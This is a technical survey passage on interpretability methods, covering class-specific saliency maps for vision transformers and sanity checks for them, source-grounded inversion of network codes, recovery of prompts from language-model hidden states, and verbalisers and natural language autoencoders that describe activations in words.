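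LeGrad repeats this at every layer and averages the maps. To get a class score partway through the network, it averages the layer's tokens and applies the final classifier. A map from an early layer therefore explains a score that the network itself does not compute, produced by a classifier that was not trained on that layer's tokens. The averaged maps still located objects well when Bousselham and colleagues tested them on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, using a CLIP model with a small vision transformer.

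| Method | Overlap with the object | Average precision | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5% | 70.3% | 108 |
| CheferCAM | 47.5% | 78.3% | 21 |
| LeGrad | 58.7% | 82.5% | 96 |

CheferCAM is a later, simpler method that weights the attention by its gradient. The overlap column depends on a fixed threshold of 0.5, which favours maps whose values happen to be distributed in a way that suits that threshold. Average precision depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, and by that measure LeGrad's lead over CheferCAM shrinks from 11 points to 4.

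It is still unclear which layers a class-specific map should include. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) presents BiCAM, which uses only the last two thirds of the layers, on the grounds that information about the class is concentrated there. BiCAM also keeps negative values, so its maps show evidence both for and against a class. But *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) traces one transformer's final class token back through the network and finds that several early layers contribute about as much as the last layer does. The two findings are compatible if early layers mostly supply features shared by many classes, but a map that omits those layers may then miss some of the evidence for the class.

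Results from convolutional networks are a poor guide to which method will work on a transformer. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between the methods' rankings averaged only 0.35. The table shows Grad-CAM's results on four of the networks. In the first column of figures, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls in a box around the object. The second gives the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object's exact outline.

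| Network | Highest point in the box | Share inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The boxes are so large that a random point falls inside one 61% of the time. A map can get a perfect score in the first column and still put half of its weight outside the object, as on Swin-B. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation, Grad-CAM does worse than chance by the first measure. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to features that vary little between positions, because every position takes in information from the whole image.

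Attention rollout and AttnLRP, a newer version of relevance propagation, are alternatives designed for attention, but they could be used on only one of the seven transformers, because the others have no class token or use forms of attention for which AttnLRP has no rules. On the one where they worked, AttnLRP's highest point fell in the box 83% of the time and rollout's 64%.

The benchmark uses only maps for the class that the network predicts, so a method that returned the same map for every class could still do well. Comparing the maps for each animal in a photograph like the one of the elephant and the zebra tests class-specificity more directly. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a test of this kind, in which 43 people saw maps for photographs that contained two labelled categories and had to name the category each map was meant to explain. They were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation,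 a gradient method whose maps hardly change from class to class, and 61% of the time when the researchers multiplied those maps by Grad-CAM's.

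## How to check that an instance-level result reflects the network's computation

A mask that fits an object neatly is weak evidence of what a network computes, because the network may also rely on the object's surroundings. A reconstruction that looks right is also weak evidence, because the resemblance may come from the image prior. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that even an edge detector, which has no access to the network, produces maps that look coherent.

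Four checks give stronger evidence:

1. Randomise the network's weights, produce the mask or picture again, and see whether it changes.
2. Delete the marked region from the photograph, then show that region alone, and measure the effect on the code or class score.
3. Repeat the search with another background and another starting point.
4. Change the internal features that the result describes, and measure the effect on the network's output.

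A result can pass or fail any of these for the wrong reason.

### Randomise the weights

Adebayo and colleagues test a saliency map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and comparing the new map with the original. They randomise all the layers at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or only one layer while leaving the rest unchanged. They motivate the test with the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the saliency map.

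A companion test compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM to be insensitive to both the weights and the training data. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM.

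Even a map of fresh random noise would pass this test perfectly. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomizing the weights changes the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell almost to zero after only the last layer was randomized. The paper also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, noise may cause part of the fall in correlation.

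The result also depends on the similarity measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer test to HiT, a vision transformer built for patch-level explanations. The maps before and after randomisation were more alike by ordinary (Pearson) correlation than by rank correlation. The low similarity supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights, though the paper takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

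A map's ranking of pixels can also stay the same when the weights change, even though the method uses the weights. Suppose a method multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and the image is (5, 0). Weights of (2, −1) give the map (10, 0), and weights of (−0.5, 3) give (−2.5, 0). In absolute value, both maps rank the first pixel above the second, because the second pixel is black and its product is zero whatever its weight. On photographs of bright objects against dark backgrounds, this method's maps would seem not to depend on the weights.

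*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the test depends on the images. The paper proposes tasks in which each image contains two objects and only one determines the label. A network trained to name the digit should give a different map from one trained to name the shape beside it, and both maps should differ from a random network's. Guided backpropagation passed this version. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method tested on a small network and synthetic images passed full randomisation. A pass or a failure therefore applies to a method as used with a particular network, set of images and similarity measure.

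Randomising a network's weights should affect feature inversion differently from a class map. The code at pool5 doesn't depend on the layers above it, so randomising those layers should leave the first-stage mask of guided inversion unchanged. Randomising the layers below should change the result but need not destroy it. Spiridonov and colleagues found that random weights often preserve slightly more of a layer's input than trained ones. A clear reconstruction from a randomised network may therefore be correct for that network. Comparing it with the trained network's reconstruction can show which details appear only with the trained weights.

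### Delete or insert the marked region

A deletion test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how quickly the class score falls. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. For an inversion, both tests use the distance between codes instead of the class score.

The main difficulty is that the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose that both pixels lie between 1 and 2 in every training image, and that the network computes

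$$s = x_1 - 10\max(0,\; 0.5 - x_2).$$

On such images the second term is always zero, so only the first pixel matters. For the image (1.5, 1.5), setting the first pixel to 0 lowers the score by 1.5, while setting the second to 0 lowers it by 5, so the deletion test wrongly ranks the second pixel first. Insertion into the empty image (0, 0) gives the same wrong order, because adding the first pixel raises the score by 1.5 and adding the second raises it by 5. Replacing the deleted pixel with 1, a value that occurs in training, gives the right order, with a drop of 0.5 for the first pixel and 0 for the second.

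No way of filling a deleted region in a real photograph is known to be neutral. Blur and plain grey have the same drawbacks here as they do as backgrounds for a mask. A generative model can fill the region with a plausible background, but it may also restore the object. Retraining the network on images with deleted regions makes such images familiar to it, but the test then measures the retrained network, not the original. The retrained network could also learn to recognise an object from the outline of the hole, such as a dog from a dog-shaped grey patch.

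Comparing the marked region with random regions of the same size and shape partly controls for the effect of unnatural images, since both deletions produce them. This comparison would not have helped with the two pixels above, where the network reacts much more to one kind of unnatural image than to another. Using several fillings guards against that better.

Deletion and insertion tests can also be circular, because the second stage of guided inversion already optimises its mask for both. Good results with the same blurred background mostly show that the optimisation succeeded. A new background, or a second network trained for the same task, provides a stricter test, though a failure on the second network may only mean that the two networks use different evidence.

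### Change the background and the starting point

A result that changes with the background or the random seed can't be attributed to the network alone. The SEAMS masks, for example, relied partly on blurred context, and their exact edges varied between seeds.

Stable results are weaker evidence than unstable ones, because a strong prior can make every search reach the same answer. Weakening the prior, as well as changing the seed, is therefore a useful check.

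### Intervene on the internal features

A reconstruction can show, at most, what information a layer encodes, not whether later layers use it. For example, Shu obtained input-domain pictures from each of the 49 patch tokens at the last layer of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, so these tokens encoded something about the photograph. But when Shu separately set each of them to zero, the class scores didn't change on any of 128 photographs, because the classifier takes only the class token as input.

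To test whether the network uses a channel, token or group of channels, one replaces its activations with other values, runs the rest of the network and measures the change in the output. As a control, one does the same to a random group of the same size. Setting activations to zero can produce a combination that no photograph would. Replacing them with their averages over many photographs is a milder change, although a combination of averages may also be unnatural.

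A small effect from removing channels doesn't prove that the network doesn't use a feature. Suppose one channel raises a score by 3 when the image contains grass and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, while removing either one changes it by 3. If two channels instead carry the same evidence and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, but removing both may change the score a great deal. Tests should therefore cover both single channels and groups.

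### Source-grounded inversion, step by step

Ordinary inversion uses only the code, but Shu's source-grounded inversion also uses the original photograph. It works back from the code to the pixels stage by stage, estimating each earlier layer's activations during the forward pass that produced the code. It needs no search, decoder or image penalty.

Backpropagation follows the right connections in reverse, but it computes sensitivities rather than recovering the input. For example, a layer with one input and one output, $h = 2x$, turns an input of 3 into 6. Sending 6 backwards multiplies it by the weight again, which gives 12 instead of 3. Larger weights exaggerate the result more. Multiplying the backward signal by 0.25 corrects this for every input to the layer.

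In a network, a matrix does the repair. Let $h$ be the code at one stage, $z$ the unknown code at the stage before, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to $z$, computed at the photograph. If $h$ has $C$ channels, the backward signal is

$$r = \frac{1}{C}\,J^\top h .$$

Shu runs 4,096 calibration images through the network, records both $r$ and the true $z$, and fits the linear map from one to the other with the smallest squared error and a small penalty $\lambda$ on large entries:

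$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[z r^\top\big]\big(\mathbb{E}\big[r r^\top\big] + \lambda I\big)^{-1}, \qquad \hat z = G r .$$

This is a *Wiener map*, after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. For image networks, Shu first applies a Fourier transform over positions, then fits a separate matrix for each frequency. Each matrix can mix all the channels, but the map can't mix frequencies.

The map also fills in what the layer discarded. For the layer that adds two pixels, the image (3, 1) has the code 4 and the backward signal (4, 4). If the calibration pixels vary independently around zero with equal spread, the fitted map returns (2, 2). If the first pixel is always three times the second in the calibration images, the map returns (3, 1). Both answers sum to 4, but the calibration images determine how the map divides that sum between the pixels. The method therefore has a prior, even though it has no explicit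 penalty on the picture.

A single map per stage works less well when the layer behaves differently from image to image, as attention and normalisation layers do. Suppose the weight is 1 for half the images and 2 for the other half, whatever the pixel value. For an input of 3, the backward signal is 3 or 12. The best single factor is about 0.294, which gives estimates of 0.88 and 3.53 for that input.

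The second repair, the *forward-consistency correction*, sends the estimate forwards through the photograph's own derivatives and compares the result with the known code. It then sends the mismatch back and uses a second calibrated map, $D$, to predict the remaining error:

$$c = J^\top\big(h - J\hat z\big), \qquad z^* = \hat z + D c .$$

In the example, the forward results are 0.88 and 7.06, while the true outputs are 3 and 6. Sending the mismatches back gives 2.12 and −2.12. The best factor for $D$ is 0.625, which moves both estimates to 2.21. That is still short of 3, but the average squared error has dropped by almost three quarters.

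With both maps calibrated, the full procedure is a single reverse pass:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep its activations, which determine the derivatives at every stage.
2. Choose a layer and the channels or positions of interest, and set the rest of the code to zero.
3. Send that code back one stage and apply $G$.
4. Apply the forward-consistency correction.
5. Treat the corrected estimate as the known code and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the pass reaches the pixels.

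### What the photograph contributes to the picture

On ResNet50, Shu used the same set of maps for 1,024 photographs, four depths and several choices of channel. For whole codes, the cosine similarity between the pixels of the picture and those of the photograph averaged 0.93 to 0.94 at each depth.

The direct comparison with iterative inversion used 16 photographs and a late layer of the smaller ResNet18. The iterative search ran for 2,000 steps from each of three starting points. Its pictures matched the target code closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.958, but their pixels had a similarity of only 0.035 to the photograph and 0.101 to one another. Source-grounded pictures had a pixel similarity of 0.939 to the photograph and took 0.14 seconds each after calibration, compared with 24 seconds for the iterative search.

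Shu acknowledges that the comparison isn't strictly matched, since only the new method uses the photograph. The new method also does worse by the older standard of matching the target code. On a larger set of 512 photographs, the codes of its pictures had a similarity to the target codes of only 0.65 for ResNet18 and 0.25 for ViT-B/32.

The pixel similarity suggests that the method might be copying the photograph. Shu first tested this by replacing the target code with zeros, which produced an exactly blank picture. This follows from the formulas, because neither map adds a constant. The control rules out a fixed template, but information could still enter through the derivatives.

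A better control is to take the code from one photograph and the derivatives from another. Shu did this and measured which of the two photographs the resulting picture resembled. The table gives average pixel similarities.

| Network | Both from one photograph | Swapped: photograph that supplied the derivatives | Swapped: photograph that supplied the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.023 |
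| Swin-T | 0.389 | 0.349 | 0.031 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.692 | 0.100 | 0.249 |

For ResNet18, the picture shows the photograph that supplied the derivatives, as clearly as if the code had also come from that photograph. Shu also kept the code fixed and gradually moved the derivatives from one photograph to the other. The picture changed with the derivatives and was equally similar to both photographs almost exactly halfway through.

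Shu concludes that the code and the derivatives jointly determine the inverse, and treats the photograph as part of the question. This definition is consistent, and pictures for different channels of one photograph differ. But in ResNet18 the average similarity between three such pictures was 0.50, so they also had a good deal in common. A sharp ResNet18 picture is therefore poor evidence that the code retained the photograph's detail. ViT-B/32 is a better case for the method because the code had more influence than the derivatives in that network.

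The control closest to weight randomisation took maps calibrated on one trained ResNet18 and used them with another. Pixel similarity fell from 0.94 and 0.88 to about zero, so the maps suit only the network they came from. Randomising a network's weights and then recalibrating would be more informative, because a random network might give an equally sharp picture.

### Interventions in 48 settings

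Shu paired the pictures with interventions on ResNet18, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32, each trained to name bird species, using 16 correctly classified photographs per network. At each of four depths, Shu ranked the channels by their activation multiplied by the gradient of the *margin*, the difference between the scores of the top two classes, and then replaced the top 1, 4, 8 or 16 channels with their averages.

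Replacing the top channels lowered the margin more than replacing random channels did in all 48 settings (three networks, four depths and four group sizes), and every confidence interval excluded zero. Setting the channels to zero instead gave the same result in every setting. At the last depth, replacing the channels that counted most against the predicted class had the opposite effect, as expected.

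These results are good evidence that the ranking finds channels the networks use, but they don't test the pictures. The ranking comes from activations and gradients, so it would select the same channels if every picture were blank. Testing a picture would require using it to predict something about the network and then checking the prediction.

### The test on GPT-2

Shu also applied the method to GPT-2 small, an early language model, to see whether it works beyond images. The target was the output of the sixth attention layer at the last of 16 tokens. The reverse pass gives a vector for each input token. Each vector's squared length, as a share of the total, indicates how much of the evidence comes from that token.

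One set of 72 texts ended in an ambiguous word such as "bank", with earlier words that settled its meaning. In a second set of 80, a noun between the subject and its verb differed from the subject in number, as "cabinet" does in "the keys near the cabinet are missing". If the inverse reflects subject-verb agreement, more of its weight should fall on the verb than on the intervening noun. The last column gives the ratio of the verb's weight to the noun's for the grammatical sentences.

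| Method | Share on the cue words, above random words | Share on the last token | Verb relative to intervening noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward signal, unrepaired | 0.178 | 0.511 | 0.49 |
| First repair only | 0.161 | 0.147 | 13.42 |
| Both repairs | 0.190 | 0.169 | 7.57 |
| Gradient times input | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.56 |

The full method put significantly more weight on the cue words than on random words in similar positions (95% interval 0.096 to 0.297). But the unrepaired signal did almost as well, and the difference of 0.012 is well within the uncertainty. Shu also chose the sixth layer because it gave the largest effect of the six tried, and the interval doesn't account for that choice. The agreement result is clearer, although the second repair made it worse.

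A further control revealed an error in the repaired inverse. GPT-2 can't use later tokens when it computes an earlier one, and the unrepaired signal puts no weight on them. But when Shu inverted codes from positions before the last token in 24 texts, the full method, which includes the repair, put 43% of the weight on later tokens, which could not have affected the code. Shu limits the main claims to the last token, which has no later ones. The same spreading probably also moves weight among the earlier tokens, where the error can't be seen.

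As with images, separate interventions identified channels that affect GPT-2's predictions. Removing the 32 most supportive channels at the last token lowered the margin between the model's top two predictions by 0.57 on average, while removing random channels had almost no effect.

### Pictures as hypotheses, interventions as tests

A few months later, *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) gave source-grounded pictures a smaller role. These pictures can suggest which channels to study, but only measurements and interventions in the network itself can show what those channels do.

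A layer that computes only the length of its input, $h = \|x\|$, shows why. The image (3, 4) has the code 5, and so do (4, 3), (5, 0) and many others. The derivatives at (3, 4) are (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying them by 5 gives back (3, 4) exactly, even though the layer has discarded everything except the length. The layer also behaves as ResNet18 did in the controls. A code of zero gives a blank picture, and multiplying the derivatives at (8, 6) by the code 5 gives (4, 3), a fainter copy of (8, 6).

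Shu then tested whether inverses predict what matters to a classifier, using 444 photographs of cats and dogs. The task was to rank eight small pixel edits to each photograph by their effect on the classifier's margin. A ranking from the network's own gradients, weighted by how pixels vary together in the data, had a rank correlation of 0.994 with the true order. The ranking from the inverse had a correlation of 0.014, indistinguishable from zero. The inverse estimates a state rather than a sensitivity, so it was unlikely to beat gradients at this task. Still, a reader who treated its bright regions as the evidence behind the classifier's decision would not have learned which edits mattered.

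The pictures did help somewhat in selecting channels. On 1,020 bird photographs, channels that Shu selected with the help of inverses did better than random channels of similar strength on four measures taken inside the network. The advantage was small (0.002 on the measure closest to the decision), and it was unclear whether the refined way of selecting channels was any better than using the full pictures.

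In the same study, Shu found that a relation could be read from a layer's code even when its effect on the model's answer depended on the prompt. Shu divided the code into four separate blocks in two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, any one block was enough to tell whether two people in a prompt had the same attribute, for all 256 pairs of names tested. Shu then altered the code along a direction for that relation and measured the effect on the choice between "red" and "blue". Rewording the prompt reversed the average effect in Qwen, from +0.0065 to −0.0018, but in Llama the effect stayed positive.

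Another experiment shows why interventions can be hard to interpret. Shu used one set of bird photographs to choose two groups of 384 neurons in one layer of ViT-B/16. Shu changed the background in 264 other photographs and weakened each group's response to the change by 10%. The table shows how much this weakening increased or reduced the background's effect on two margins, in hundred-thousandths of a score unit.

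| Weakened group | Coot against brambling | Black swan against ruffed grouse |
|---|---|---|
| A | +19.3 | −10.9 |
| B | −7.6 | +40.5 |

Weakening group A made the first comparison more sensitive to the background and the second less sensitive, and weakening group B did the reverse. Both margins came from the same forward pass, so the same neurons can oppose the background's influence on one decision and support it on another. The effects are tiny, partly because the intervention was weak, but all four confidence intervals exclude zero.

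The result also depends on which group of neurons is chosen. In another layer of the same network, the block of neighbouring neurons that Shu had selected to oppose the background's influence showed an effect of only 0.5 on the same scale, which could have been chance. With the same photographs and weights, an equally large group of neurons scattered through the layer showed an effect of 30.9. A null result for one group is therefore weak evidence that a layer's information goes unused, and a positive result applies to the output measured.

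## How to invert the hidden states of language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, called its *embedding*, and every layer then computes a new vector, or *hidden state*, for each position. Researchers can invert these hidden states much as they invert the codes of images, but they have to change the search because a small gradient step from a token's embedding usually gives a vector that belongs to no token, whereas a small step from an image gives another image.

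Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1 and 3, and a unit computes $4 - 5|e - 1.6|$ from the embedding $e$. Gradient ascent on $e$ ends at 1.6, where the activation is 4. The nearest real token has embedding 1, where the activation is only 1.

### Activation maximisation over tokens

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search over the tokens themselves and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. Prompts that merely maximise an activation are usually gibberish, so they add a fluency term, which serves as the prior:

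$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} \log P\big(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i\big).$$

Here $f(t)$ is the unit's activation on the prompt $t$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $P$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The best value of $\lambda$ varies from unit to unit, so the method runs several values side by side:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
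2. Use the gradient to shortlist 512 promising tokens for each position of each prompt.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
4. Run all 256 variants through the model and keep the best one for each $\lambda$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, which helps the search escape poor local maxima.

One run on Pythia-12B, an open language model, takes about 200 seconds and produces prompts ranging from fluent ones with moderate activations to garbled ones with high activations.

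One neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases that introduce examples. Synthesised prompts that raised its activation above 5 nearly all contained such a phrase, including the Spanish "ejemplo", the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie example, if". A search through ordinary text would be unlikely to find these combinations. The synthesised prompts also reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any equally fluent passage in 500 million tokens of text.

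Many unrelated prompts produced activations of up to 5, so the maximum was again a poor guide to the rest of the range. Single runs were also unreliable, since the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 random starts. For another neuron, in layer 3, even the strongest prompts had no clear theme. They contained words for components, numbered list items and the word "depending".

Thompson and colleagues also tried to excite random directions in seven layers. Their method beat a scan of 100 million tokens when fluency didn't matter, but the scan did slightly better when they required roughly ordinary text, so the method's advantage on these directions came from unusual prompts. *ADAPT* (2026) states the same objective for sparse autoencoder features and describes an extension that periodically uses a language model to generate new variations on the current prompts.

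### Exact recovery of the prompt

Discrete inputs make the search harder, but they also make inversion much less ambiguous. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so each one can have its own hidden state, whereas a small code can't distinguish all possible images because pixel values are continuous.

Suppose two pixels can take only whole-number values from 0 to 255, and a layer computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The images (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same code only if $w_1 = w_2$, which has probability zero if the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Every other pair of images also shares a code with probability zero, and there are finitely many pairs, so with probability one no two images share a code. The adding layer of the earlier sections, with both weights equal to 1, is an exception.

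Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a similar result for transformers in which each position depends only on itself and earlier positions. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- Every component is a *real-analytic* function, which means that a power series describes it around each point. Common activation functions such as GELU qualify, but the ReLU, with its sharp corner, does not.
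- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, any two different prompts have different hidden states at their last tokens, with probability one. For two given prompts, the squared distance between these states is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. They also show that a gradient step cannot map a set of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so the result still holds after training. Someone can create an exception deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

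The theorem doesn't account for rounding in computer arithmetic, so direct tests matter too. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a match. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. None of the resulting 343 billion pairs per model matched.

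Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the hidden states at every position of one layer. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "ab". The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT computes that state for a, b and c and finds that a matches. It then computes the second state for "aa", "ab" and "ac" and finds that "ab" matches. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most a million trials. The last hidden state alone also determines the prompt in principle, but a blind search would have to check about $10^{94}$ candidates, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to later work.

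On GPT-2 small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, a tenth of them random sequences. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order instead of using gradients to guide the search. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that stored hidden states deserve the same legal protection as the text itself.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that this kind of invertibility holds only for restricted inputs. If arbitrary vectors can replace token embeddings, many inputs can again produce nearly the same output, and a search for the original input may end far from it.

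### Why full recoverability says little about use

The theorem also holds before training, so exact recovery can't show what a model has learned to keep.

It also doesn't account for how strongly a hidden state represents each piece of information. Suppose the input is two digits and the code is $x_1 + 0.001x_2$. The code of (3, 1) is 3.001, which reveals both digits. If the next layer only checks whether the code exceeds 2.5, the second digit never matters. Nikolaou and colleagues correctly argue that when a method fails to find some information in a hidden state, the information is still there. However, it can be in a form that no later layer uses.

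### InversionView: the inputs that a model barely distinguishes

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, look for every input whose activation is close to the one under study, not just for an exact match. For an input with activation $z^q$, they define the *ε-preimage* as

$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z^q) \le \epsilon\},$$

where $D$ is a distance, such as the length of the difference divided by the length of $z^q$. In the example with two digits, $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows codes within about 0.3 of 3.001. All the inputs from (3, 0) to (3, 9) qualify and no others do, so the set shows that the activation mainly represents the first digit. A single reconstruction, even the correct one, would show a 3 and a 1 and give no hint that the 1 hardly matters.

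To find such inputs, Huang and colleagues train a decoder to reproduce inputs from activations, then make its output more varied by adding noise to the activation and sampling less likely tokens. They run every sample through the original model and measure how far its activation is from the target, so they can exclude samples the decoder got wrong. Details invented by image decoders usually aren't checked this way. The text decoder can still miss whole groups of inputs, which would make the activation seem more specific than it is. Huang and colleagues checked for this by listing the inputs exhaustively in one task and by constructing counterexamples.

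One of their tasks is to count letters. A small transformer with two layers reads a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and predicts 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. It is right 99.5% of the time. For a string in which the model has to count "g" and "g" occurs three times, the samples changed as follows:

| Activation | What the nearby inputs had in common |
|---|---|
| At the second "g", after attention in layer 1 | The letter "g", with counts of three or four |
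| At the second "g", after the MLP in layer 1 | The letter "g" and a count of exactly three |
| At the colon, after attention in layer 2 | A count of three, for various letters |

Here "the second 'g'" means the one after the bar. The first layer counts the letter and makes the count more distinct, and the second copies the count to the colon and largely drops the letter. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing attention outputs with those from a string that differed in one character. When they first replaced the output at the letter in layer 1, this accounted for the whole change in the prediction, and then replacing the output at the colon in layer 2 had almost no further effect. When they replaced the output at the colon first, that replacement accounted for the whole change.

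The method also explained errors in a model that adds three-digit numbers. To predict the first digit of the answer, the model reliably used the hundreds digits and the carry from the tens, but not a carry that starts in the ones. In 256 + 147, for example, the tens digits add to 9, so the first digit is 4 only because the ones carry over. All the model's mistakes on the first digit came from missing this kind of carry.

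One weakness is that the result depends on the choice of $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ in the two-digit example, only the inputs from (3, 0) to (3, 4) qualify, so the second digit seems to matter. With a small enough $\epsilon$, the set contains only the original input, as the injectivity theorem implies. Huang and colleagues chose values that gave coherent concepts, so it is less surprising that the concepts were coherent. A small difference between hidden states may also matter later in the network. In the counting model, inputs with three and four "g"s were hard to tell apart before the MLP, which then separated them. The largest model they studied was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

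### Models trained to answer questions about activations

Reading dozens of sampled inputs for each activation is slow. Another approach is to train a language model, called a *verbaliser*, to describe activations in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how Pan and colleagues obtain training data for LatentQA, an early version of this approach. They use a control prompt to give the model under study, the *target model*, an attribute such as a persona. They then record the resulting activations and pair them with questions and answers that another language model writes about the attribute. The verbaliser learns to answer the questions from the activations.

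Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a wider range of tasks, which also included answering yes-or-no questions about texts and predicting the tokens before or after the ones whose activations they receive. They then tested the verbalisers on tasks outside this training. In one, the verbaliser had to name a secret word that Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned the target models to hint at but never state. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It matched or beat such methods on all four main tasks. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it is often wrong and gives an answer even when it has little basis for one.

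A verbaliser may answer correctly by recovering the prompt from the activations and then using its own knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it read anything beyond the prompt. For example, any capable language model that recovers the phrase "the currency of Japan" can supply "yen". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this possibility, known as *text inversion*, makes such verbalisers hard to evaluate.

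Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for it on questions of this kind from earlier studies. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% correctly from the prompt alone, the same share as a LatentQA verbaliser answered from activations. Ministral-8B answered 68% correctly from the prompt, compared with 61% for the verbaliser.

They then fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, so that the verbaliser couldn't know the answers. When the biographies followed cultural associations with the names, the verbaliser gave the right country for 72% of people. The figure fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes, and to zero when they used invented countries. In the reverse test, only the verbaliser had learned about the invented people. It was given activations from a model that knew none of them, and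 still got 12% to 45% of answers right, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains some of the correct ones, but even the guesses came from the verbaliser's own training.

These results show that verbalisers can fill gaps with their own knowledge, but not that they always do. On a similar test with shuffled attributes, Karvonen and colleagues' verbalisers got about 14% right for open models, up from 5% without training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations named a secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, although the target models never state it. Text inversion can't supply a word that isn't in the text, but a verbaliser that recovered the hints might sometimes guess it.

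### Natural language autoencoders

Question-and-answer training needs activations whose content the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by scoring an explanation on how well another model can rebuild the activation from it:

1. Record a hidden state $h$ from the target model and scale it to length 1.
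2. Give $h$ to the verbaliser, a copy of the target model, in place of one token's embedding. The verbaliser writes an explanation $z$.
3. Give only $z$ to a *reconstructor*, a shortened copy of the target model, which outputs an estimate $\hat h(z)$.
4. Train the reconstructor to reduce $\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$, and use reinforcement learning to favour explanations that lead to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require the explanation to be readable or true. Some early runs produced increasingly garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to describe what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text. This keeps the explanations readable, but the verbaliser also learns from the summaries what a plausible explanation looks like. The trained systems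 explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered this only slightly, so there was little sign that the wording carried a hidden code.

Researchers can test an explanation causally by editing it. In one example, an explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's hidden state at the end of a line of verse mentioned "rabbit" as a coming rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, reconstructed a hidden state from each version of the explanation, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model then stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

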